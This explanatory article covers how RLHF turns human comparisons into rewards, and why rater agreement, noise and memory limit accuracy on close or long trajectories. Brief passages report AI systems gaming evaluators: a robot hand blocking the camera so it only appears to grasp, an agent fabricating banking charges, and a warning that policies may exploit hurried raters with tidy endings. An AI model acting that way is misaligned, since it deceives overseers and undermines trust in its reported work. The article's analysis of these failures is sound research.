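# Can human comparisons capture what people want when agent behaviour is hard to judge?

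## How comparisons of behaviour are turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers use it where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Few people could define a backflip by its joint angles or a tactful reply by its word choice, but most can pick the better of two attempts. Software uses many such choices to work out a numerical score for behaviour, and a training algorithm then adjusts the AI system until its behaviour scores well.

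The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that is still being updated, lists it as one of several components of language-model training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. AI models now supply many of the comparisons, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. How well the method serves people depends on whether the raters' choices reflect what people want and on how the fitting procedure uses those choices.

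### Agents, rewards and returns

Lambert explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The thermostat is the agent. At regular intervals it reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action from the reading, such as "heat whenever the room is below 70". In a modern AI system, the policy is a neural network. A day's record of temperatures and heater actions is a trajectory, and an hour of that record is a segment.

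The reward is a number assigned to each moment. In Lambert's thermostat example, it is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the partial return is the sum over a segment. If the thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes, an hour in which five of the six readings are within two degrees of the target has a partial return of 5.

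In ordinary reinforcement learning somebody writes the reward formula, and the algorithm finds a policy with a high return by trial and error. RLHF does without the formula. Suppose the people in the room cannot define comfort but can say which of two hours they liked better. Training then goes through four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the software cuts two segments out of the resulting trajectories.
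2. A rater looks at both and says which is better.
3. The software adjusts a second neural network, whose output is the learned reward, so that the segments raters chose get higher totals than the segments they rejected.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more of the learned reward.

The changed policy produces new behaviour, raters compare segments of that, and the cycle continues.

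### From choices to numbers

A choice is a yes or a no and a reward is a number, so the third step needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Researchers in reinforcement learning also call it the Boltzmann model of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(return of A − return of B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

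The function σ turns any number into a probability. When the two returns are equal, the rater picks either segment half the time. The factor β, the choice sharpness, sets how strongly the gap between the returns affects the choice. With β = 1, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better segment, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. With β near zero the rater chooses almost at random, and with a very large β the rater almost never errs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

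Fitting the reward means finding the values that make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log σ(β(return of chosen segment − return of rejected segment))

The sum runs over all comparisons. An answer adds almost nothing to it if the answer's probability under the learned reward was close to one, and a lot if that probability was close to zero.

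For example, suppose the learned reward has one unknown, w, the reward for each comfortable reading. Uncomfortable readings earn zero, and β is 1. Segment A has five comfortable readings and segment B has three. Of 100 raters who compare the two, 80 choose A. The difference in partial return is 5w − 3w = 2w, so the best fit has σ(2w) = 0.8. The inverse of σ is the logarithm of the odds, so 2w = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 and w ≈ 0.69.

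Minimising the loss gives the same answer, w = 0.69. At w = 0, the formula predicts that each rater is equally likely to choose A or B, and the total loss over the hundred answers is 69. At w = 0.69 the total falls to 50. At w = 2 the formula predicts that 98% of raters will choose A, and the loss rises to 82 because twenty people did not. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that, in general, minimising this loss pulls the predicted win rates towards the observed ones.

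The fitted reward also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has judged. Between an hour with six comfortable readings and an hour with two, the gap is 4w, so it predicts that 94% of raters will prefer the hour with six. Suppose raters split 80 to 20 on that pair as well, perhaps because a fifth of them misread the chart regardless of what it shows. No value of w gives 80% for both pairs. The best compromise is w ≈ 0.43, which predicts 70% for the first pair and 85% for the second. More answers of the same kind would not help, because the problem is the formula.

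### What the formula takes for granted

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model. Preferences are transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number captures quality. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so choosing between five comfortable readings and three is exactly as hard as choosing between two and none. Comparisons are independent and don't depend on who is judging. The version for trajectories also assumes that raters add up the reward in a segment, though they might instead judge the agent's decisions, and that they can see everything that contributed to that reward.

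Real raters break these rules. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different feature dominates each comparison. It also cites a proof that when groups of raters have different preferences, choices between two options alone cannot reveal what each group wants. The fit still returns one score, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues is not a neutral "human preference" because it depends on which pairs the developers sampled and on the preference model and loss they chose.

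The case for using the formula anyway rests partly on a theorem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contains the proof, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates it in a simpler form. Suppose the formula is true and somebody knows the exact choice probability for every pair of possible trajectories. Those probabilities then fix the return of every trajectory up to one additive constant. The argument is the thermostat calculation again:

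return of A − return of B = (1/β) × ln(P/(1 − P))

Each preference probability gives the difference in return between two trajectories, so setting one trajectory's return to an arbitrary value determines all the others. Adding the same constant to every return never changes which policy is best. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is also unknown, but this doesn't change the best policy either. How the return is divided among individual moments may remain ambiguous, but perfect comparisons are still enough to choose a policy in the same environment.

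The theorem requires raters to make mistakes. Raters who always picked the better hour would reveal that six comfortable readings beat four and that four beat one, but not whether a guaranteed four is better than a coin toss between six and one, which depends on the sizes of the gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the error rate reveals those sizes because raters err often when the gap is small and rarely when it is large. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* warns that the result depends heavily on this exact pattern of errors and on unlimited data. If raters err because they are tired or have missed a detail, those errors also make the estimated gap smaller. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the assumption about errors false in practice but adopts it as an optimistic case, expecting real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

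### The 2017 experiment

Researchers had been learning rewards from comparisons for some years before 2017, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that the method could train deep neural networks with little human time. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Raters, mostly contractors, compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of one- to two-second clips per task. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human work.

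A rater could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The software counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs marked "can't tell". The instructions asked for the clip "in which better things happen" and told raters to judge only what they saw. For Atari, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, since a short clip often does not show what a game is about.

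The team altered the preference model in one respect. Under the plain formula, errors die out as the gap between two clips grows, but a person can press the wrong key on the easiest pair. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(return of A − return of B) + 0.05

The method assumes, without measuring it, that 10% of human answers are random. Half of those are right by luck, so the assumed error rate is 5% and no predicted probability can exceed 95%. This limits how much a single wrong answer can affect the loss. When the predicted rewards differ by 10, a wrong answer adds about 3 to the loss, compared with about 10 without the adjustment.

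With 700 human answers per task, the robots came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with an artificial rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the artificial ones to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human answers did about as well as the same number of artificial answers or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer artificial ones. They named mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which answers arrived as possible causes of the gap, but did not separate their effects.

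In two cases, agents learned better from human judgements than from the official reward. For a walking robot called Ant, raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this guided learning better than the built-in bonus for standing upright. In the racing game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which helped the agent where random exploration rarely succeeds. In the best-known result, which had no official reward, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, given in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours, and that a reward formula which took the researchers two hours to write produced a clumsier flip. The evidence is thin in places, because each result with human raters comes from a single training run, and team members did the rating for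 the backflip and for two of the robot tasks.

The findings on clip length still matter because any later system faces the same trade-off. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked poorly, and matching the results from clips would have taken far more answers. The reward network learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The team chose the shortest length at which this proportion held. That choice was based on raters' time, and it doesn't show how often raters are right at each length.

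In Qbert, a game about changing the colour of blocks by hopping on them, the agent never learned to clear the first level from human answers. With artificial answers, it eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method could therefore learn the game, and the problem was probably the human judgements. The paper suggests that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

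In Pong, when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it prolonged the same rally endlessly. Human error did not cause this, because the comparisons came from the artificial rater. They covered only early play, so the learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. Christiano and colleagues concluded that raters have to keep giving feedback while the policy changes. OpenAI's announcement reported another failure, in which a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

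### Whole answers as single steps

For language models, the unit of comparison is a whole answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The setup is much simpler than a video game. The model receives one prompt and writes one answer, the learned reward gives that answer one number, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine that pays out once per pull. The return in the preference formula is therefore a single score for the whole text instead of a sum over moments.

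To save time, raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking was split into 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

Treating an answer as one step is convenient, but it loses detail. In the robot experiments, each choice covered a second and a half of movement. A choice between two essays covers every sentence in them and doesn't show which sentence decided it. If the answer is an afternoon of work by a coding agent, one choice covers hundreds of actions.

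### Why agreement is not accuracy

Learning a reward from comparisons involves three quantities: the true reward, which stands for what people want; the rater's judgement of two particular segments; and the learned reward, which is a function fitted to many such judgements. In the Atari experiments, the true reward was the game's score, which the team hid from the agent; the judgement was a contractor's key press; and the learned reward was a network's output. Outside such experiments, nobody has access to the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are not ground truth, since people produce them under instructions and time pressure. A rater may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

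A learned reward can therefore predict raters' choices well and still be mistaken. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose answers they had trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other raters. Machine-learning papers call this figure accuracy, meaning how often the learned reward matches raters' judgements. Here, accuracy means how often a rater's answer matches the true reward. That rate is usually unknown, and developers often report how often raters agree with each other instead.

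The two are easy to confuse. Take two raters who are each right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two options, both wrong means the same answer, so they agree 68% of the time. Agreement here understates accuracy. If their mistakes overlap more than chance would produce, agreement rises and accuracy stays where it was:

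| Questions both raters get wrong | Agreement | Accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent mistakes) | 68% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% (identical mistakes) | 100% | 80% |

The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was right about 84% of the time, though the agreement rate doesn't show that the errors were independent. Either way, their average accuracy on questions with a right answer could not have been above about 86%, because whenever two raters disagree on such a question, one of them is wrong.

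Statisticians often correct agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026) reviews in *Counting on Consensus*, subtracts the agreement that guessing would produce. For the independent pair above, with both options equally common, kappa is 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa does not correct for mistakes that raters share. James notes that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do the same by pushing people towards superficial judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing working conditions may also bias raters' judgements in the same direction, and that neither averaging nor agreement checks would remove this bias. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not shown that the effect occurs.

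Low agreement is fairly common on newer tasks. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build interactive worlds from videos, all three raters gave the same verdict on 31 of 81 comparisons. Ties counted as a separate verdict, which makes full agreement harder to reach. The researchers also repeated 12 questions without telling the raters, who gave the same answer on 8. Twelve is a small sample, but if a rater gives two different answers about the same pair, at least one is wrong, unless the pair has no right answer.

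## Judging trajectories that differ only slightly

People contradict themselves most often when two options are nearly equal. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a mathematical explanation, the law of comparative judgement. He applied it to things people can rank without a measuring instrument, such as the seriousness of crimes, and it applies equally well to comparisons between two segments of a robot walking.

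### Why small differences produce errors

On Thurstone's account, nobody perceives the value of an option exactly. Each look produces an impression, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The rater compares the two impressions and picks the higher one. If option A is really better by Δ, the gap between the impressions is Δ on average, but it varies with a standard deviation of √2·s because both impressions contribute error. The rater is right whenever the gap comes out positive:

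P(correct) = Φ(Δ/(√2·s))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below z. With s = 1, a difference of 1 gives Φ(0.71), or about 76% correct answers. A difference of 0.2 gives Φ(0.14), or about 56%, which is little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Thurstone's law gives a curve almost identical to the Bradley–Terry formula with a choice sharpness β of about 1.2/s, so β depends on how precisely raters perceive the options.

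More raters can make up for small differences, but the number needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Suppose several people judge the same pair independently and the majority decides. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, nine raters are enough at a difference of 1, but about 210 are needed at a difference of 0.2.

The formula above assumes that the errors in the rater's two impressions are independent. Thurstone's general law allows them to be correlated, and positively correlated errors partly cancel in a comparison. If a poor camera angle makes both robots look equally slow, the rater can still see which is faster. With a correlation of 0.9, accuracy at a difference of 0.2 rises from 56% to 67%. This is a reason to show both segments from the same angle and at the same playback speed.

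Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, tested the basic prediction of Thurstone's law on simulated robots that turned a dial, hammered a nail or walked. They grouped pairs of segments by the gap in their programmed reward, the formula a benchmark's designers write to score behaviour. As the gap grew, raters stated a preference more often, and their preferences matched the programmed reward more often. Both results fit the prediction, though the samples were small and the researchers did the rating themselves.

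### Were the raters wrong about the pen?

Raters appear to have done worse than chance on one task in Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom. In this task, the hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared human preferences on the task with the programmed reward. The preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in a dataset recorded from human demonstrations, and 55% of the time in one recorded from a policy that imitated demonstrations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to exceptionally noisy human labels.

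The raters behind the labels that Yang and colleagues used were probably experts, so inexperience is unlikely to be the explanation. The labels cover 100 pairs per dataset, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) released them with their work on *Preference Transformer*, a type of reward network. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), who trained on the same release in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, describe its human labels as the work of experts. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the pen task, but for their maze, walking and robot-arm tasks the researchers themselves watched three-second segments and could give a neutral answer. If they labelled the pen the same way, the raters knew robotics well. A separate, crowd-labelled version of Adroit comes from *Uni-RLHF*, for which Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning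 to compare segments from many tasks, including the pen.

Thurstone's law also can't explain a contradiction rate of 60%, because perceptual noise can lower accuracy only to 50%. Either luck played a part or the raters were judging something different from what the formula measured. Luck is possible with so few pairs. In 100 coin tosses, the number of heads falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. The 55% figure is well inside that range and the 60% figure is at its edge. Human answers and the programmed reward had little to do with each other on these pairs, but the results don't show which was wrong.

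Kim and colleagues also found high disagreement between people and programmed rewards on all the tasks they checked, and they attributed it to flaws in the rewards. In one example, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, the formula gave a higher score to a segment in which the robot was nearer the goal but lying on its back. The human rater chose the robot that was still on its feet, which is surely closer to what people want. But a robot on its back is easier to see than a difference of a few degrees in the angle of a pen. The problem with the pen formula is instead that its reward is sparse, meaning it is given only at or near success. A segment in which the hand almost brings the pen into position may score no higher than one in which it fumbles, although a person would see the progress.

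Training results seem to support the raters' judgments. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained policies on the same pen labels and scored them with the programmed reward. These policies scored 76 and 75 on the two datasets, while policies trained directly on the programmed reward with a standard algorithm scored 54 and 51. If most of the labels had been wrong, policies trained on them should have done badly.

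This argument is weaker than it looks. Mu and colleagues warn that scores on D4RL, the collection of recorded data that includes these pen datasets, can stay high even when the reward is wrong. An algorithm that stays close to competent recorded behaviour may do well whatever the labels are. The same doubt applies to Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels. With one training algorithm, policies trained on these labels scored between 57 and 66 on the two pen datasets, and policies trained on labels computed from the programmed reward scored between 50 and 65.

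Asking the same raters about the same pairs again would help distinguish between the explanations. Raters who could not see the difference would often contradict themselves, while raters who applied a different standard from the formula would mostly repeat their answers. Without such a test, the 60% is best read as disagreement with a formula, not as the error rate of human raters.

### What simulated raters leave out

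Human answers are expensive and hard to check, so researchers often test their methods on simulated raters. The simplest one, like the artificial rater in the 2017 experiment, always picks the segment with the higher programmed reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made this rater fallible in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with five kinds of imperfect behaviour:

| Simulated rater | Rule |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
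| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier moments in the segment |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both segments earn too little |
| Tying | Answers "equal" if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, however easy the pair |

The short-sighted rater multiplies each reward by a factor once for every step between it and the end of the segment. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the end. The benchmark can combine the rules, so one simulated rater may be short-sighted and also make mistakes.

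These simulated raters are useful for testing how a method handles a known kind of error. But all five start from the exact programmed reward rather than from images, and how similar two segments look to a person may not match how close their total rewards are. The simulated errors also lack a common cause, such as a camera angle that misleads everyone, so averaging removes most of them. If the programmed reward doesn't penalise a robot for being on its back, the simulated raters can't either.

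The omissions can change which method looks best. Kim and colleagues trained two kinds of reward network on four datasets of hopping and walking robots. With answers from the simplest simulated rater, which never errs, policies scored 80 on average with either network. With human answers, policies scored 62 with the standard network and 84 with the one from *Preference Transformer*.

### Letting raters answer "equal" or "can't tell"

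A rater who has to choose between two indistinguishable segments will guess. The obvious remedy is to let people decline, and Thurstone's law can be used to estimate how much this helps. Suppose that s = 1 and that a rater presses "equal" whenever the two impressions differ by less than 1:

| True difference | Correct when forced to choose | States a preference | Correct when stating one |
|---|---|---|---|
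| 0.2 | 56% | 48% | 59% |
| 1 | 76% | 58% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 92% | over 99% |

Letting raters decline to choose helps most on moderately difficult pairs. On the closest pairs, it removes half of the answers and leaves the rest nearly as unreliable as before, because a rater who sees a clear difference there has usually been misled by noise. If 56 of 100 forced answers favour A, that is weak evidence that A is slightly better, and some of that evidence is lost when raters can answer "equal" instead.

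Developers then have to decide what a declined comparison means. Most count "equal" as half a vote for each trajectory, as in the 2017 experiment. This pushes the two learned returns together, because the loss for such an answer is lowest when they are the same. Dropping the pair has no effect on them. The choice matters little if the real gap is 0.2, but suppose the gap is 3 and the rater declined because the video was confusing. With β = 1, counting the answer as half a vote wrongly pushes a correctly learned gap towards zero, about nine times as strongly as it would at 0.2. Developers can avoid this by offering a separate "can't tell" answer, since a single neutral button doesn't distinguish it from "equal".

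Mu and colleagues leave skipped pairs out of the reward but still learn from them, because a skip is evidence that people find two segments hard to tell apart.

### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

Their method, CLARIFY, uses this evidence to decide what to ask next. It trains a neural network to represent each segment as a point in an abstract space. Training pushes two points apart if a rater stated a preference between the segments, and pulls them together if the rater skipped the pair. It also groups preferred segments together and rejected segments together. CLARIFY then uses the distance between two points to predict whether a person will be able to tell the segments apart.

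To choose new questions, the software finds the distances at which people's clear answers have outnumbered their skips, and samples new pairs mostly from those distances. From that sample, it picks the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most, since answers to those should help improve the networks. Raters answer a batch, the networks train again and the cycle repeats.

Mu and colleagues tested the method with people on a simulated walking robot. They compared it with OPRL, an earlier method that relies on disagreement between reward networks alone. Each method had three runs of 100 questions:

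| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which raters stated a preference | 63% | 53% |
| Stated preferences that matched the programmed reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

The match improved a lot, but the test was an easy one. The raters were again the researchers. Their instructions told them to compare how stably the robots stood, then how well they moved, then how upright they were, and the programmed reward is built from the same components. A match therefore shows that raters could apply the instructions to the pairs they saw, but it is weaker evidence that the instructions capture good walking. There was also plenty of room for improvement. In the paper's main experiments, CLARIFY reached a return of 796 on this task with 200 questions to a simulated rater that skipped close pairs and otherwise made no errors.

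The comparison also shows a weakness of choosing questions only by how much reward networks disagree. On the dial task, a simulated rater that skipped close pairs could answer 76% of CLARIFY's questions but only 32% of OPRL's. Reward networks often disagree about a pair because its segments are nearly equal, and people also find those pairs hard to judge.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs by a geometric rule that needs no earlier answers. It draws random pairs of segments from a robot arm's practice and measures how widely the gripper's positions are spread in each. It keeps the pairs with the most movement, since a rater can learn little from an arm that hovers in one place. From these, it keeps the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most. A rater can easily compare an arm that moves towards a door handle with one that moves away from it.

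On six simulated tasks, the better of two versions of SENIOR succeeded in 97% of attempts after a million training steps, compared with 54% for the method it was built on. This doesn't show that the questions were easier for people, because a scripted rater answered them by always following the programmed reward. SENIOR also gives the agent a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states that resemble preferred ones, so the 97% reflects both the bonus and the choice of questions. Even when the rule selects movements in different directions, which are easy to tell apart, people may still find it hard to say which is better, particularly when the options differ in kind.

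### What easy pairs cannot teach

Choosing clear pairs makes raters' answers more accurate, partly because it leaves out the hard comparisons. If raters only compare a robot that walks with one that falls, they will nearly always be right, but the learned reward will contain little information about the difference between walking well and walking very well.

In principle, easy comparisons with a third segment could reveal a small difference between two others. Suppose two good segments differ by 0.2, and a poor one is 3 below the better segment and 2.8 below the other. Under Thurstone's law with s = 1, raters prefer the better segment to the poor one 98.3% of the time and the slightly worse segment to the poor one 97.6% of the time. Using that small gap to identify the better of the two good segments, with the same 95% reliability as before, would take about 4,500 answers, while comparing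 them directly would take about 210. Raters make the most errors on hard comparisons, but each answer can provide far more information about a small difference.

This holds only if the errors are random. When raters can't see the difference that matters, they may judge by one that doesn't, such as which robot moves more smoothly. If they all judge by the same irrelevant difference, even 210 answers will lead to the wrong conclusion. The case for avoiding close pairs is therefore stronger when raters are likely to share a mistake than when they are merely unsure.

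An experiment by Mu and colleagues suggests that asking only the clearest questions makes results worse. When they changed CLARIFY to choose only the pairs predicted to be most likely to get a clear answer, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on a task of sweeping an object into a target area. They think the chosen pairs had become too similar to one another. That explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test whether judgments of fine distinctions in particular had become less accurate.

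Rajaram and colleagues deliberately accept a similar loss. Their method ignores which segments raters compared with each other and rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred segments as a group. This makes it less sensitive to flipped labels, but they acknowledge that it gives up fine-grained rankings. They still recommend the Bradley–Terry approach when the labels are good and the recorded behaviour is expert.

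Comparing trajectories gets harder as training succeeds. Early on, some trajectories are much better than others, so many pairs are easy to judge. Later, the policy rarely fails and its trajectories resemble one another. Most of the remaining easy pairs set a new trajectory against an old failure, and judging them mainly confirms what the learned reward already contains. Developers can then pay for many judgements of each close pair, or rely on the learned reward to rank good behaviours that nobody has compared.

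## Judging long trajectories

Long trajectories can be hard to judge even when one is far better than the other. In the 2017 experiment the clips lasted a second or two, so raters could watch both clips in full. A coding agent may take 200 steps on one task, each with a command, its output and a paragraph of reasoning. When a record is this long, raters read only part of it, and they misremember some of what they read or give it the wrong weight. They may also read the step where a run went wrong without noticing the mistake, because its effects appear much later.

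### What partial reading costs

Suppose two runs of 200 steps look alike, except that one step in one of them is a decisive mistake. A rater reads 40 randomly chosen steps of each run. The chance that the mistake is among them is 40/200, or 20%, and then the rater picks the other run. Otherwise the rater guesses, and half the guesses are right:

P(correct) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The rater reads 80 steps across the two runs and is right only 60% of the time, ten points above chance. That margin grows in proportion to the share of each run read, so reaching 90% accuracy would take reading 160 steps of each run.

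Adding raters is inefficient if each one only votes. When everyone reads a different random sample, it takes about 65 raters for the majority to be right 95% of the time, because raters who are guessing outnumber the few who saw the mistake. If raters could report what they found, 11 would be enough, since there is a 91% chance that at least one of them reads the crucial step. If they all read the same 40 steps, such as the first 20 and the last 20, extra raters add nothing. A shared reading habit produces a systematic error, which a policy trained on the choices of hurried raters can learn to exploit.

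The calculation also assumes that a rater who reads the mistake recognises it and still gives it weight when choosing. Let f be the share of steps read, r the chance of recognising the mistake on reading it, and m the chance that it still counts at the moment of choice. Then

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × f × r × m

A rater who reads everything (f = 1) is right 78% of the time when r = 0.7 and m = 0.8. Paying raters to read more increases only f.

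### Mistakes that surface later

A mistake is hard to recognise when it looks like ordinary progress. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, describe an agent that had to review someone's subscriptions using a simulated banking site, a word processor and a networking site. At step 14 it skipped seven real automatic payments and made up charges instead. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in both a saved memo and a draft post. A rater who opens the post sees tidy figures and would have to check the bank records to find out that they are false.

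Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs by six AI models on tasks like this one, which took about 60 steps on average. Mis-clicks and typing errors, which usually show on the next screen, caused only 19% of the failures. In the rest, the agent misread something, planned badly, or stopped at the wrong time. These mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them surfaced only at the final step. The figures describe when errors came to light during the runs, and a person watching might notice them earlier or later. But the ten graduate researchers in AI who looked for the origin of each failure went through the action history, screenshots, tool outputs and saved files, which is much more information than someone gets from watching a recording once.

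### How people remember a long experience

The best-known evidence on memory for long episodes comes from experiments on pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 people to hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial used the other hand and began the same way, but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed gradually to 15 °C, which most people still found painful but distinctly less so. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

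The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more. The preference formula that developers use for trajectories adds up the reward at each moment, so if pain is a negative reward, the formula predicts that people will choose the short trial. Kahneman and colleagues proposed instead that people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last, which psychologists now call the peak–end rule. People also give little weight to how long the episode lasted, a tendency known as duration neglect.

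Some invented numbers show the difference. Let the pain be 8 out of 10 for the first minute of either trial, and let it fall steadily from 8 to 6 in the extra half-minute:

| Way of judging | Short trial | Long trial | Less painful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all seconds | 480 | 690 | Short |
| Average per second | 8 | 7.7 | Long |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 7 | Long |

The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people add up the moments of an experience, but it can't distinguish the peak–end rule from a plain average. *Combining Experiences Over Time* points out that much psychological research makes a weaker assumption, that people's perception of a whole experience moves in the same direction as their perception of its parts. The experiment contradicts this too, because adding a painful part made the whole seem better.

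Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in hospital patients. They asked 154 people to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and to rate the total pain afterwards. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients' ratings of total pain correlated at 0.67 with the average of their worst pain and their pain in the last three minutes, and at 0.03 with the procedure's duration.

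That study only observed patients, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) ran a randomised trial with 682 of them. For half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure at 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, against 4.9 for the others, a small but real difference.

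Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) later pooled 174 estimates from many such studies. People's overall judgements correlated at about 0.58 with the peak and end, and duration had no significant effect. But the average of all moments predicted the judgements about as well as the peak and end did. Duration neglect therefore has better support than the claim that people ignore everything except the peak and end.

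The cold-water and colonoscopy studies concern people's memories of their own pain, so applying them to raters who judge an AI agent is an inference. Raters feel no pain when an agent deletes a file, and they can scroll back, take notes or search the record. The end of a run may also deserve extra weight, since it determines what the user is left with. Unlike pain that ends with the procedure, a false figure added to a memo at step 14 is still there at step 200.

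If the inference holds, raters will be too lenient towards a run that did damage early but finished with neat tests and a confident summary. They will also hardly distinguish ten minutes of wasted effort from two hours. Researchers could test the first prediction much as Kahneman and colleagues did, by adding a harmless, tidy ending to half of a set of flawed runs and checking whether raters prefer the longer versions.

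### Comparing a day's work

Some of the best measurements of how people compare long pieces of work come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal work, nursing and engineering. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables made by people and AI models. By the experts' estimates, a professional takes an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours, to produce one of these deliverables.

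Each comparison took over an hour on average. The first time experts graded a given task, they needed 109 minutes, more than a quarter of the time it takes to do the task. The contractors who compared robot clips in 2017 needed only three to five seconds per comparison, a rate of around a thousand an hour.

Even with that much time, the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If there were only two possible answers and the experts' errors were independent, that figure would fix each expert's accuracy, a:

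a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, which gives a = ½ × (1 + √(2 × 0.71 − 1)) ≈ 0.82

On these assumptions each expert would be right about 82% of the time, but neither assumption quite holds. Graders could also declare a tie, and when one did so while the other picked a winner, Patwardhan and colleagues counted half an agreement. Two people choosing at random among the three answers would score 56%, compared with 50% if there were only two answers. The experts' errors may also be correlated. The team removed the models' names from the files, but graders may have recognised a model's style, and xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts who share an opinion of AI work could then make the same mistakes, and 82% would be too high.

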